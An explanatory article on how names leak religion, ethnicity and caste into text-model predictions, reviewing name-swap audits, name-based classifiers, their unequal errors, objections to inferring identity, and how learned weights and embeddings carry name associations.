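# Names as proxies for religion and ethnicity in text-based models: how they leak into predictions and what debiasing does

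## Names, protected groups and text models

A person's name often suggests their religion or ethnicity. A text model can use this information in its predictions even when the person's group isn't stated in the input. This can happen wherever software processes documents about people, such as job applications, loan files and court records.

In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained a simple model to predict whether courts had granted bail, using 10,000 Hindi-language cases from Uttar Pradesh, a large state in northern India. For each case, the model received five keywords from the facts and arguments and two crime categories, such as theft or murder. Where a keyword was a Hindu or Muslim name, the researchers replaced it with a name from the other community, left the other inputs unchanged and ran the model again. Overall, the predicted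 probability of denial differed by 0.237 between the Hindu and Muslim versions, but the direction varied with the crime. In murder cases, the prediction changed from denial to bail more often when the model received a Hindu name, while in dowry cases a Hindu name more often changed it from bail to denial. The experiment is small, and a name among the keywords may not be that of the accused. Girhepuje and colleagues also warn that the result describes the model and is not evidence of bias in the courts.

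Yet the alleged offense was the same. How did the name affect the prediction, and would deleting it have made the model treat Hindus and Muslims alike?

### From words to a prediction

A text model first converts words into numbers. Older classifiers count how often each word occurs in a document, multiply each count by a weight learned from past cases and add up the results. They then assign one of two labels, depending on whether the total is above or below a threshold. If "Salim" occurred more often in refused applications than in granted ones, training can attach a negative weight to "Salim" just as it would to "knife". The bail model is a decision tree, a related type of classifier that applies a series of simple tests to the seven items.

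Neural classifiers represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) studies a design in which one network processes the embeddings in order and condenses the text into a single list of numbers, and a smaller network turns that list into a label. Current language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, split text into words or pieces of words, give each piece a list of numbers, and revise those numbers over many layers based on the surrounding text. They then compute a probability for every possible next piece and use these probabilities to generate an answer one piece at a time. The answer can be a score, a yes or no, or a page of written judgment on an applicant.

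All of these designs treat a name as another word in the input. Unless a developer adds a step to remove it, the model processes the name along with the person's qualifications or the facts of the case.

### Religion, ethnicity and race

Religion, ethnicity and race are group labels that people apply to themselves and to others. Religion is the faith a person holds or grew up in. Ethnicity is membership in a community with a common descent, language or culture. Race is a broader category that societies build largely on ancestry and appearance. However, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, say that social scientists often treat race and ethnicity as synonyms, and the paper itself uses "race" for both. Religion gets much less attention in this research. The paper's surveys asked Americans to judge people's race, citizenship,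 income and education from 600 names, but not their religion.

Many legal systems protect people from unequal treatment on these grounds. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. Under the rules of the EEOC (2014), a person may have a case if an employer denied them an opportunity because their name, or their spouse's name, suggests a national origin group. The rule still read that way in February 2026.

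Names correlate with group labels because families and communities choose them with group identity in mind. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) explains that naming customs tend to record whatever a society finds important about a person, including religion, descent and, in South India, often caste. But the correlation is imperfect. Immigrant parents may weigh a name that asserts their origins against one that spares their child from discrimination. Settler societies forced Western names on Indigenous people, and many Chinese people use a Western name at work. Names also change through marriage and adoption, and Black and white parents in the United States choose some of the same ones. A name is therefore inconclusive evidence of a person's group, though it is sometimes the only evidence a reader has.

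One name can also point to several labels at once. *Muslims in France* (2013) describes an experiment that used the same CV for Khadija Diouf, Marie Diouf and Aurélie Ménard. Diouf is a Senegalese surname, so the two Dioufs appear to share an origin and differ in religion. Comparing only Khadija Diouf with Aurélie Ménard could not separate a reaction to Islam from a reaction to African descent. Any test that compares "Mohammed" with "Matthew" has the same problem.

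### Proxies and leakage

A proxy is a feature that stands in for a group label because it correlates with the label and influences the model's output. Calling zip code a proxy for race in lending describes a correlation in the population, as Tschantz (2022) points out in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, whereas saying that a credit model *uses* zip code as a proxy is a claim about the model. The definition in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) requires both a strong association with the protected group and a causal effect on the output. Names are a standard candidate, and *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) lists them among potential proxies, alongside visual features and the languages people speak at home.

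Some lawyers define proxy discrimination more narrowly. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) sets out a definition by Prince and Schwarcz under which it occurs only when a feature predicts the outcome because group membership itself is causally linked to that outcome. A feature that merely correlates with the group falls under the broader category of indirect discrimination. The distinction could matter for the bail model. Girhepuje and colleagues suggest that its skew may come from the larger number of Hindu cases in the data. If so, the model's use of a name might change the prediction without counting as proxy discrimination under the narrower definition.

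Leakage is information about group membership that reaches a model's input, internal representation or output although nobody supplied the label. Elazar and Goldberg count a group label as leaked if a separate classifier can predict it better than chance from the numbers in the model's internal representation. They trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative, on data in which a blind guess about the author's race would be right half the time. Given only the network's internal numbers, a classifier predicted race correctly 64.5% of the time, though the network's task did not require that information. The setting favored leakage because the race labels came partly from the wording of the tweets. The result also shows that text can leak race through dialect, even without the author's name.

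### Recoverability, name sensitivity and group gap

Recoverability is how well a classifier or reader can infer a person's group from a text. It can be high even when the model doesn't use the group information. Suppose every application has an unmistakably Hindu or Muslim name, but the model scores only years of experience, which are the same in both groups. A reader could infer every applicant's group, but swapping the names wouldn't change any scores, and the two groups would score equally well.

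Name sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when only the name changes. Suppose members of two Christian denominations use the same first names in the same proportions, and a model scores every Anna above every Maria. The model is arbitrary and unfair to Marias, but the names don't indicate denomination, and the two denominations get the same average score.

A group gap is a difference between groups in a result, such as the approval rate or the true positive rate (the share of people in a class whom the model correctly assigns to it). Suppose a model ignores names and selects only holders of a rare license, which 2 in 1,000 people have in one group and 1 in 1,000 in the other. It would select people from the first group at twice the rate of the second. If the groups are equally large and the rest of the text gives no clue, guessing someone's group from whether they hold the license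 would be right about 50.05% of the time.

That last figure cannot be exactly 50%. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proved that if a model's selection rates differ enough between groups, its inputs must reveal the group to some extent, because the decisions themselves are a clue. The clue may be very faint, however. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that when a model selects almost nobody, the ratio between groups' selection rates can be large even if guesses about group membership are no better than chance.

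A model can also discriminate without producing a gap between groups. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses zip codes to favor white applicants, then evens out the totals by offering loans to other people who have shown little interest in borrowing. The bank is still sorting people by race, even though its approval figures look balanced. Conversely, Tschantz notes that when a model uses a proxy and produces a gap, the gap may come from some other part of the model.

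### The résumé experiment

The usual way to test whether a name matters is to change only the name. Researchers in Britain began sending employers matched applications in about 1970, although some did not fully match the applicants' skills. In the best-known study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, clerical work, administration and customer service.

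The researchers used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would expect a person with each name to be. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the records but which many people did not associate with that group. They sent four résumés to most job advertisements, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name like Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones and the other a name like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

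Résumés with white-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time, against 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding names, which makes the white rate about 50% higher. The researchers estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.50% to 10.79% under white-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% under African-American-sounding names, and chance could easily explain the smaller rise. Most individual advertisements showed no difference between the two groups, mainly because 83% of them produced no callbacks. Employers favored the white applicants in 8.4% of advertisements and the African-American applicants in 3.5%.

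Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so the names caused the gap in callbacks, but it is harder to establish what employers inferred from them. A name like Latoya might suggest a poor background as well as a race. To check this, they looked at the education of mothers who had given their children each name. If class were driving the result, names with better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks within each race and sex. Those names tended to draw fewer callbacks in all four groups, but with at most nine names in a group, none of the correlations was statistically significant, so the check weakens the class explanation but doesn't rule it out. Caution is still warranted because respondents in a study by Crabtree and colleagues expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment also measured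 callbacks, not job offers, and its deliberately distinctive names do not represent every African-American applicant.

Testers can apply the method to a model with a name swap, replacing a name with one associated with another group and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The test is cheaper and more precise with a model than with employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages over thousands of applications because they could not expect an employer to judge the same résumé twice. A tester can run the same document through a model repeatedly, and apart from any randomness in how the model generates answers, a change in the output can only come from the name.

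### The argument for removing names

If names cause the problem, the obvious remedy is to mask them, which means deleting them or replacing them with a placeholder before training or using the model. Masking is a form of what researchers call blindness, which means keeping the sensitive attribute away from the model. The simple argument for masking has four premises.

1. The name carries nothing the task needs. Being called Emily or Lakisha has no bearing on whether someone can do a job, so the model loses no useful information.
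2. The disparity flows through the name. Groups receive different results because the model responds to their names, and the gap will close once it no longer sees them.
3. Nothing else in the text reveals the group. There are no residual cues, meaning other words that still give the group away, such as a place of worship, a home town or a language.
4. The labels used to measure accuracy are themselves fair. Accuracy here means agreement with recorded outcomes, such as past hires or bail rulings. Feldman and colleagues observe that if a model owed its accuracy to past discrimination, a lower score may be the result one wants.

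If all four premises hold, masking removes the disparity at no cost in accuracy.

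## What a name reveals about religion and ethnicity

Much of what a name reveals about religion and ethnicity comes from the language it derives from. Muslim names in South Asia derive mostly from Classical Arabic, Persian and Turkish, while Hindu names derive from Sanskrit or from Dravidian languages such as Tamil (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, *It's All in the Name*, 2023). Religious custom widens the difference, as Islamic naming guides in the region recommend Arabic names from the Quran and advise parents to avoid names that resemble Hindu ones. In Lebanon, Shia names often include Hussein or Ali, and Maronites, who belong to an Eastern Catholic church, often have French-influenced names (Dasanaike, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, 2026).

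Surnames can also indicate caste. In Bihar, a state in eastern India, Paswan, Chamar and Dusadh are well-known surnames of the Scheduled Castes, the legal category for historically disadvantaged Dalit communities. But the names of village heads in Rajasthan, in the northwest, lack consistent caste markers, so a reader who can tell caste from a surname in Bihar will do much worse in Rajasthan.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi expect names to indicate religion more reliably than race, because religions often have explicit rules about naming. No such rules separate Black and white American names, and Black families in mostly white neighborhoods increasingly choose names that sound white.

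### Reading religion from letters

India's census publishes religion only as totals for sub-districts and larger areas. Researchers studying, for example, whether Muslims get their share of welfare payments therefore often have to infer religion from lists of names. An earlier program, Name2community, looked up each part of a name in a reference list, but it could classify fewer than two-thirds of the names that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tried. Their classifiers learn patterns of letters, so they can classify names and spellings that weren't in the training data.

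The training data came from a 2006 survey of more than 115,000 rural households in 17 Indian states, which recorded each respondent's name, the name of a parent or spouse, and the respondent's self-reported religion. The researchers labeled everyone Muslim or non-Muslim, trained the models on 80% of the records, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the remaining 10%. For a second test, they took 20,000 heads of household in rural Uttar Pradesh and labeled their religion by reading the names. Two annotators working independently agreed on 99.91% of these households. When the researchers labeled 1,000 names from the survey by hand, their labels matched the self-reported religion 99.2% of the time.

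The program puts each name in capitals, marks where each part begins and ends, and cuts it into overlapping runs of letters. KHAN yields K, H, A and N, then KH, HA and AN, then longer runs. It gives each run a number that rises with the run's frequency in the name and falls with its frequency across all names, so distinctive runs count for more than common ones. A linear classifier then takes a weighted sum of these numbers, as older text classifiers do with word counts. The researchers tried two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), alongside neural networks that learn letter patterns directly from the names. The SVM did about as well as the best network, and they preferred it.

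Accuracy is a misleading measure for this task because only 9% of the survey's respondents were Muslim. A model that labeled everyone non-Muslim would be right 91% of the time. The researchers therefore report F1, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of people labeled Muslim who are Muslim. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. The SVM figures below come from the preprint, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), with F1 averaged over Muslims and non-Muslims.

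| Test set | Names used | F1 | Precision for Muslims | True positive rate for Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National survey | Own name | 95.6% | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| National survey | Own name and relative's | 97.3% | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Rural Uttar Pradesh | Own name | 91.5% | 82.7% | 88.0% |
| Rural Uttar Pradesh | Own name and relative's | 96.7% | 94.9% | 93.7% |

A relative's name helped most in Uttar Pradesh, where nearly 60% of the records gave only a first name. F1 was about 85% for people with only a first name and about 96% for those with a first and last name. A relative's name also helps because Muslims in rural India do not always have Arabic names, but non-Muslims very rarely have Islamic ones, so a single Islamic name is strong evidence that a household is Muslim. In one household, made up of Lal Babu and Ali Hasan, a neural network put the probability of a Muslim name at 0.00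 for the first and 0.99 for the second. A further classifier that combined the two correctly labeled the household Muslim. A loan file that names an applicant's father can therefore reveal the applicant's religion even when the applicant's own name does not.

The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to find which letters most influenced the decisions. This method works backward from a neural network's output and divides the score among the input characters. F, Q and Z contributed most toward "Muslim". Sanskrit lacks the sounds these letters represent, so names with Sanskrit roots seldom contain them. P, V and X contributed most toward "non-Muslim", because Classical Arabic lacks the sounds they represent in Indian names. A letter's effect also depended on the letters around it. D counted toward "Muslim" inside UDDIN, an Arabic ending that means "of the religion", and toward "non-Muslim"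 inside DEV, Sanskrit for "god".

A similar classifier made possible one of the largest studies of Indian courts. *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) tested whether judges favored defendants of their own religion. The court records did not state anyone's religion, so the researchers trained a neural network on 1.4 million names of people who had taken a national railway exam and whose religion was on file. The network processes the letters of a name forward and backward, which lets it distinguish Khan, a distinctly Muslim surname, from Khanna, a non-Muslim one. It was more than 97% accurate on names outside its training data. Using its labels, the researchers found that on average judges did not favor defendants of their own religion.

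Ash and colleagues left a name in the court records unlabeled if the network gave it between 35% and 65% probability of being Muslim. They could label 98% of judges but only 80% of defendants, mainly because many defendants' records lacked a first or last name. A check of 100 labeled names again found 97% accuracy, but it covered only names that had passed the filter. The annotator also judged religion from the name, so the check could not catch errors for people whose names suggest the wrong religion.

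### Why the size of the group matters

The same name can be strong evidence in one place and weak evidence in another. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(Muslim | name) = P(name | Muslim) × P(Muslim) ÷ [P(name | Muslim) × P(Muslim) + P(name | other) × P(other)]

The left side is the probability that someone with the name is Muslim. The right side contains the share of Muslims who have the name, the share of other people who have it, and each group's share of the population.

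Suppose 2% of Muslims and 0.1% of other people have a certain name, making it 20 times as common among Muslims. In a town of 100,000 people where 14% are Muslim, roughly the share in India, 280 of the 14,000 Muslims and 86 of the 86,000 others have the name. Someone with the name is Muslim with probability 280/366, or about 77%. In a town of the same size where 1% are Muslim, 20 Muslims and 99 others have it, and the probability falls to 20/119, or about 17%.

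The same arithmetic applies to classifiers. On the national survey, the SVM correctly labeled 94.1% of Muslims from their own names and wrongly labeled about 1% of non-Muslims as Muslim. Since 9% of respondents were Muslim, nine in ten of its "Muslim" labels were right. With the same error rates in a population that was 1% Muslim, fewer than half of those labels would be right. A classifier's published accuracy therefore depends on the population it was tested on.

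### Surnames, addresses and first names in the United States

American work mostly concerns race, because the Census Bureau publishes the racial makeup of surnames and has no such table for religion. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau uses to look for discrimination in lending. It starts from the racial breakdown of a person's surname and adjusts it for where they live. Li (2023), in *Can We Trust Race Prediction?*, gives the formula:

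P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

For example, a surname's bearers might be 40% Black and 60% white, and a zip code might be home to 3 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its white ones. Multiplying the surname and zip code figures for each race gives a ratio of 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, so the probability that a resident with this surname is Black rises from 40% to 67%. BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, and it can go wrong for people who live where few others of their race do. Dasanaike cites work by Argyle and Barber, who found that BISG was most likely to mislabel minority residents as white in wealthy, educated neighborhoods.

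First names help distinguish Black from white Americans, who often share surnames but have more distinctive first names. Li compiled a table of 1.2 million first names. Tables still fail on rare names. The census table covers only surnames with at least 100 bearers, so it omits many African and Eastern European names, such as Semuyaba and Jurczewsky. Li also trained a neural network on the letters of first and last names in voter records from all 50 states to cover such names. Most of the white, Hispanic and Asian labels in those records were not self-reported, but the test used 200,000 small-business borrowers who had stated their own race, in a sample that matched the national population.

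| Group | F1, BISG (surname and zip code) | F1, network (full name) | F1, network (full name and zip code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 87.2% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| Black | 68.2% | 64.2% | 74.7% |
| Hispanic | 84.9% | 83.1% | 84.1% |
| White | 90.5% | 88.6% | 91.1% |

The BISG column leaves out people whose surnames were not in the table, between 5% and 13% of each group. Adding an address improved the network's results most for Black borrowers, whose names the network most often confused with those of white borrowers. It made no difference for Asian borrowers. Li notes that someone with the surname Li is probably Asian wherever they live.

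Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi expected names to separate religions better than races. In the supplement to their paper, they tried the letter-based method on voters in North Carolina, where their best model reached an average F1 of 62% over five racial groups, even with zip codes. In India, the SVM reached 77% over six religions from a single name. This is a fairer comparison than the 96% for Muslims and non-Muslims, since two groups are easier to sort than five. The results support their expectation, though one of the five American groups was a mixed "other" category that no method could sort well.

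### What current language models can infer

All the methods so far need a table or a set of labeled names for each population, but current language models do not. Dasanaike gave them only a name, sometimes a location, and a list of groups to choose from. In a test on 10,000 Florida voters, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched voters' self-reported group 83.8% of the time with the full name and county, 82.8% with the full name alone, and 69.7% with only the surname. BISG, with surname and county, reached 68.2%. The gap between Gemini and BISG was largest for Black voters, of whom Gemini identified 81.7% and BISG 48.8%.

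BISG looks weak here partly because it had no first names. A later study of 35 models, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026), compared them with a version of BISG that used more of the name, and the models' lead shrank to 83.8% against 78.0%. Two DeepSeek-V4 models, whose weights anyone can download, came within one point of that version of BISG in every state. On 1,000 local officials from a 2025 dataset by Lee and Velez, Gemini identified race correctly 90.4% of the time from name and city, against 88.8% for Lee and Velez's method, which combined names with photographs of faces.

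There is much less evidence on religion, but Lebanon offers a good test because its voter rolls record each person's sect. Dasanaike's January study drew 500 voters from each of seven sects. Gemini 3 Flash identified the correct sect 64.3% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. It identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters, 86.4% of Shia and 76.8% of Sunnis, but only 55.2% of Druze and 12.2% of Roman Catholics, slightly worse than guessing. In a sample of 500 Indian voters, its estimates of the Hindu and Muslim shares came within half a percentage point of the census.

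Results for caste depended heavily on region. Choosing from four official categories, Gemini was right for 74.0% of landowners in Bihar and 57.0% of village heads in Rajasthan. For Scheduled Castes alone, it was right for 97.3% in Bihar and 48.0% in Rajasthan. It also distinguished members of parliament from Scheduled Castes from those from Scheduled Tribes in 129 of 130 cases, but the model may have learned about some of these public figures individually.

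These results measure recoverability and not name sensitivity, since the researcher asked each model outright for a group label.

### Where names mislead

Indian Christians are one of the clearest examples of a group whose religion is hard to identify from names. Of the 421 Christians in the six-religion test, the SVM labeled 147 as Hindu. Adding a relative's name only reduced this to 125, because people who convert to Christianity in India often keep their original names, and their relatives had similar names. The model also labeled 30 of 52 Jains and 74 of 551 Sikhs as Hindu. Hindu, Jain and Sikh names grew out of related languages. A text model could therefore treat Muslim names differently from all others and still have little basis for telling a Christian from a Hindu.

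Marriage can give a woman a surname from another group. The problem is small in India, because fewer than 1% of marriages cross religious lines. When the SVM had only women's own names, its F1 for women on the national survey was 92.4%, still somewhat lower than for the whole sample, but women made up only a tenth of the training data. Adding a relative's name nearly eliminated the difference. In Britain and the United States, where around nine in ten women take their husband's surname, a marriage between ethnic groups is more likely to mislead a classifier.

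Some names are common to several groups. Li gives the example of Dorothy Brown, a name from which even a human reader can hardly tell whether the person is Black or white. Other names are misleading. Li's network failed to identify Felicia Gray, Barbara Middleton and Karen Ross as Asian, although all three had described themselves that way. Marriage, adoption or an anglicized name could explain such cases, but the name alone doesn't show which. Some apparent errors may also come from the records. The North Carolina voter file lists a Pang Yeng Chang as Hispanic and a Miriam Gonzalez as Asian.

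Transliteration, which means writing a name in another alphabet, also produces variant spellings. Fatima may appear as Fathimaa in Indian records, and a program that looks for exact matches would treat the two as unrelated. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026), a study of Indian politicians, infers caste from surnames and handles variant spellings by converting each surname into a list of numbers, so that variants lie close together. Letter-based classifiers also tolerate spelling variation, because Fatima and Fathimaa share most of their letter sequences. Masking names from a fixed list of spellings would miss many variants that these models can still classify.

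### Unequal errors

An average score can hide near-total failure for a small group. *raceBERT* (Parasurama, 2021) trained a language model on the names of 13 million Florida voters and reported an average F1 of 86%. F1 was 91% for white voters, 66% for Black voters and 1% for American Indians and Alaska Natives. The model identified about one in a hundred people in this last group, but they made up only 0.3% of the data, so the failure barely affected the average.

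*Equal accuracy for Andrew and Abubakar* (Hafner, Peifer and Hafner, 2023) audited three widely used classifiers on equal numbers of names from each ethnic group, taken from Britain's register of company officers. EthnicityEstimator, trained on the British census, identified 95% of Chinese names and 80% of Pakistani ones, but only 37% of African and 16% of Caribbean names. NamePrism, trained on names from emails and Twitter, identified 80% of Anglo-American names and 38% of African ones. Accuracy also differed by sex, with NamePrism identifying 79% of Arab men and 63% of Arab women.

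Hafner and colleagues trace these differences to two causes. The first is that some groups have few names in the training data. NamePrism's developers collected about ten times as many names from Britain as from South Africa, although the countries have similar populations. The second is that some groups' names are inherently harder to classify. Irish names overlap with British ones, whereas nearly 40% of Vietnamese people share the surname Nguyễn, which makes them easy to identify. More training data would help mainly with the first problem. The audit also used nationality, taken from the company register, as a stand-in for ethnicity, so a British citizen with Pakistani parents would count as British. Some of the errors may therefore come from the benchmark rather than the classifiers.

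### Objections to inferring identity from names

Gautam and colleagues argue that nobody should infer an individual's identity from a name, partly because researchers cannot know the error rate without asking the people concerned, and an error rate from one population does not carry over to another. There is also no good way to handle uninformative names. Assigning them to the most likely group produces errors in the same direction, while dropping them, as Ash and colleagues did when they left a fifth of defendants unlabeled, changes who is in the study. Gautam and colleagues also point out that error rates differ between groups. In a study they cite, classifiers mislabeled people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African 55–75% of the time, but white, Chinese and Korean people less than 10% of the time.

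The usual reply is that statistics about groups can be accurate even when some individuals are misclassified. If a classifier mislabels equal numbers of Muslims and non-Muslims, its estimate of the Muslim share will still be right. When researchers applied one of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models to more than 25 million households in Uttar Pradesh, its estimates of the Muslim share in each sub-district had a correlation of 0.978 with census figures. Both Parasurama and Hafner et al. endorse name classifiers for studying groups but not for decisions about individuals. EthnicityEstimator enforces this by accepting only lists of at least 100 names and returning only totals.

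The reply works only when the errors balance out, and often they do not. Among the North Carolina voters whom BISG could classify, 33,839 were Black, but it labeled only 21,729 people as Black. Even balanced errors distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants from one group and 60% from another of equal size. If a classifier puts a random fifth of each group into the other, the measured approval rates will be 76% and 64%, and a 20-point gap will look like a 12-point one. Researchers can reduce such distortions by using probabilities instead of assigning each person to one group. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, 2026) extends this approach to groups without census tables by combining local population figures with lists of typical names, some of which language models generated. The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the people given a 70% probability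 of belonging to a group do belong to it.

Some studies that use names don't need to infer anyone's identity. Gautam and colleagues accept research into what models associate with names and, with some reluctance, tests on imaginary people. Swapping the name on a fictitious application requires only a name that suggests a group. Measuring the gap between groups of real applicants is harder to defend if the group labels come only from names.

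The most serious objection is that a tool that sorts people by religion or ethnicity could help someone persecute them. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi answer that Indian employers and landlords already recognize religious names, that rioters could sort a public list by hand, and that the government holds census data on religion. Their answer is persuasive for a landlord with ten applicants but weaker for someone who wants to sort a whole population, because their models can classify at least 50,000 names a second, fast enough to sort 25 million households in less than ten minutes.

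## How associations with a name reach a prediction

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi trained their classifiers to sort names by religion. A model that screens loan or job applications can score two applicants differently because of their names even if its developers never thought about religion. The difference can come from the past decisions used to train the model, from the general text used before that, or from a summary that another model wrote.

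### Weights learned from past decisions

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Their files are identical except for the names, and no name occurs in both groups. The lender approved 60% of group A and 45% of group B. A developer then trains a logistic regression on these decisions.

Logistic regression works with log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal. In the simplest version, the model has a baseline, b, and one weight, w, for having a group A name:

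ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w × (1 for a group A name, 0 for a group B name)

Training finds the b and w that best reproduce the past decisions. For group B, ln(0.45 ÷ 0.55) is −0.20, so b is −0.20. For group A, ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) is 0.41, so w is the difference between the two, about 0.61. A model with a separate weight for each name would make nearly the same predictions, as long as each name was common enough for its approval rate to be close to its group's.

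A weight of 0.61 multiplies the odds of approval by 1.83. In a model that also used other information, the name would matter most for borderline applicants. Changing a group A name to a group B name would lower a 90% chance of approval to 83%, but a 50% chance to 35%.

The gap can also widen when the lender turns probabilities into decisions. If it approves everyone whose predicted probability is above 50%, it will approve all of group A and none of group B, so a 15-point gap in the old decisions becomes a 100-point gap in the new ones. Real files differ from one another, so the change would usually be less extreme.

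The effect is weaker when the groups share names. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B have one type of name, and everyone else has another. The past approval rates would then be 57% for the first type and 48% for the second, and the weight would shrink to about 0.36. The model would also treat some people as if they belonged to the other group, which would help members of group B with the first type of name and hurt members of group A with the second.

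The weight doesn't show why the approval rates differed. The model would learn the same weight whether the lender discriminated or knew something relevant that the files left out. The bail model from Uttar Pradesh has the same problem because it learned from court outcomes.

### Associations learned from general text

A name can affect a prediction even if it never appeared in the past decisions a model learns from. Many text models start from embeddings or a language model already trained on a large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts.

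Suppose a classifier scores reference letters using embeddings with two numbers per word. Words like "reliable" have a high first number, so the classifier has learned to multiply the first number by 2 and the second by −1. A name with the numbers (0.3, 0.1) adds 0.5 to the score, while a name with the numbers (0.1, 0.3) subtracts 0.1. The classifier scores the two names differently even though neither was in its training examples. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word, but the arithmetic is the same.

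*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) gives an example from web search. In the embedding it studied, computer science terms were closer to male names than to female ones. A search engine that used the embedding could therefore rank John's page above Mary's, even if the pages were otherwise identical.

The standard test for such associations comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They used GloVe, an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, which represents each word by 300 numbers. They measured how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each name gets a score:

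s(name) = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

The pleasant words include "love" and "peace", and the unpleasant ones include "murder" and "poison". The effect size, d, then compares two groups of names:

d = (average s for European-American names − average s for African-American names) ÷ standard deviation of s across all the names

With 32 names in each group, the effect size d was 1.41, compared with 1.50 for flowers against insects. The researchers also tried 16 names per group from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment and got 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. They took this to support the idea that unconscious associations helped cause the gap in callbacks.

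These effect sizes are easy to misread. The maximum is 2.0, according to an earlier draft, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. The effect size d measures how cleanly the two groups of names separate, so even a tiny difference in cosine can produce a d of 2.0 if the difference is the same for every name. The comparison is also relative. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found that both groups of names were closer to positive emotions than to negative ones, and that European-American names were closer still. The test also involves no hiring decision, and the 2016 draft assumes that being close to pleasant words corresponds to being invited to an interview.

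Caliskan and colleagues chose their groups of names in advance. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm to find the groups. It sorted American first names into 12 clusters, using only their embeddings from a model trained on Google News. It then sorted 30,000 common words into 64 topics and picked the words in each topic most strongly associated with each cluster. To rule out coincidences, the researchers randomly rotated the names relative to the words 10,000 times and kept only associations stronger than the rotations usually produced.

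The clusters differed by race, sex and age, although the algorithm had no data on any of these. They also provide some of the scarce evidence on religion. One cluster, which included Yael and Moses, was close to "kosher", "synagogue" and "rabbis". Another, which included Kamal, Maryam and Rohan, was close to "halal", "mosque", "fatwa", "martyrs" and "slum". Rohan is usually a Hindu name, so the algorithm linked Islamic terms to a cluster that mixed religions. When American crowd workers matched words to names by common stereotypes, their most frequent choice agreed with the algorithm 72% of the time for this embedding.

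Ordinary words can carry the same associations. In this embedding, "hostess" was closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" was closer to "cornerback". A college sport listed on a résumé could therefore change an applicant's score for a job in ways that correlate with race and sex, even with the name removed.

How much these associations affect decisions is less certain. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, cited by van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found that bias measured in embeddings did not meaningfully correlate with bias in the applications built on them. An embedding test shows that a name's associations could affect a prediction, but finding out whether they do requires swapping names in the finished model's input.

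### Rare names

A name's rarity may also affect its embedding. Van Loon and colleagues trained separate embeddings on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and ran Caliskan's test on each. Areas whose embeddings put Black names closer to unpleasant words had higher scores on a psychological test of implicit bias, with a correlation of 0.23. But three other measures had the opposite relationship with embedding bias. For example, areas with more racial resentment in surveys had less bias in their embeddings.

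The researchers then controlled for how often Black names appeared in each area's tweets relative to white names. The coefficient for implicit bias fell from 0.23 to 0.06, and none of the five relationships remained statistically significant. They explain that people use positive words more often than negative ones and that embeddings tend to group words by frequency, so rare names end up closer to negative words. Black names are rarest where few Black people live, so the test showed bias there regardless of what people thought.

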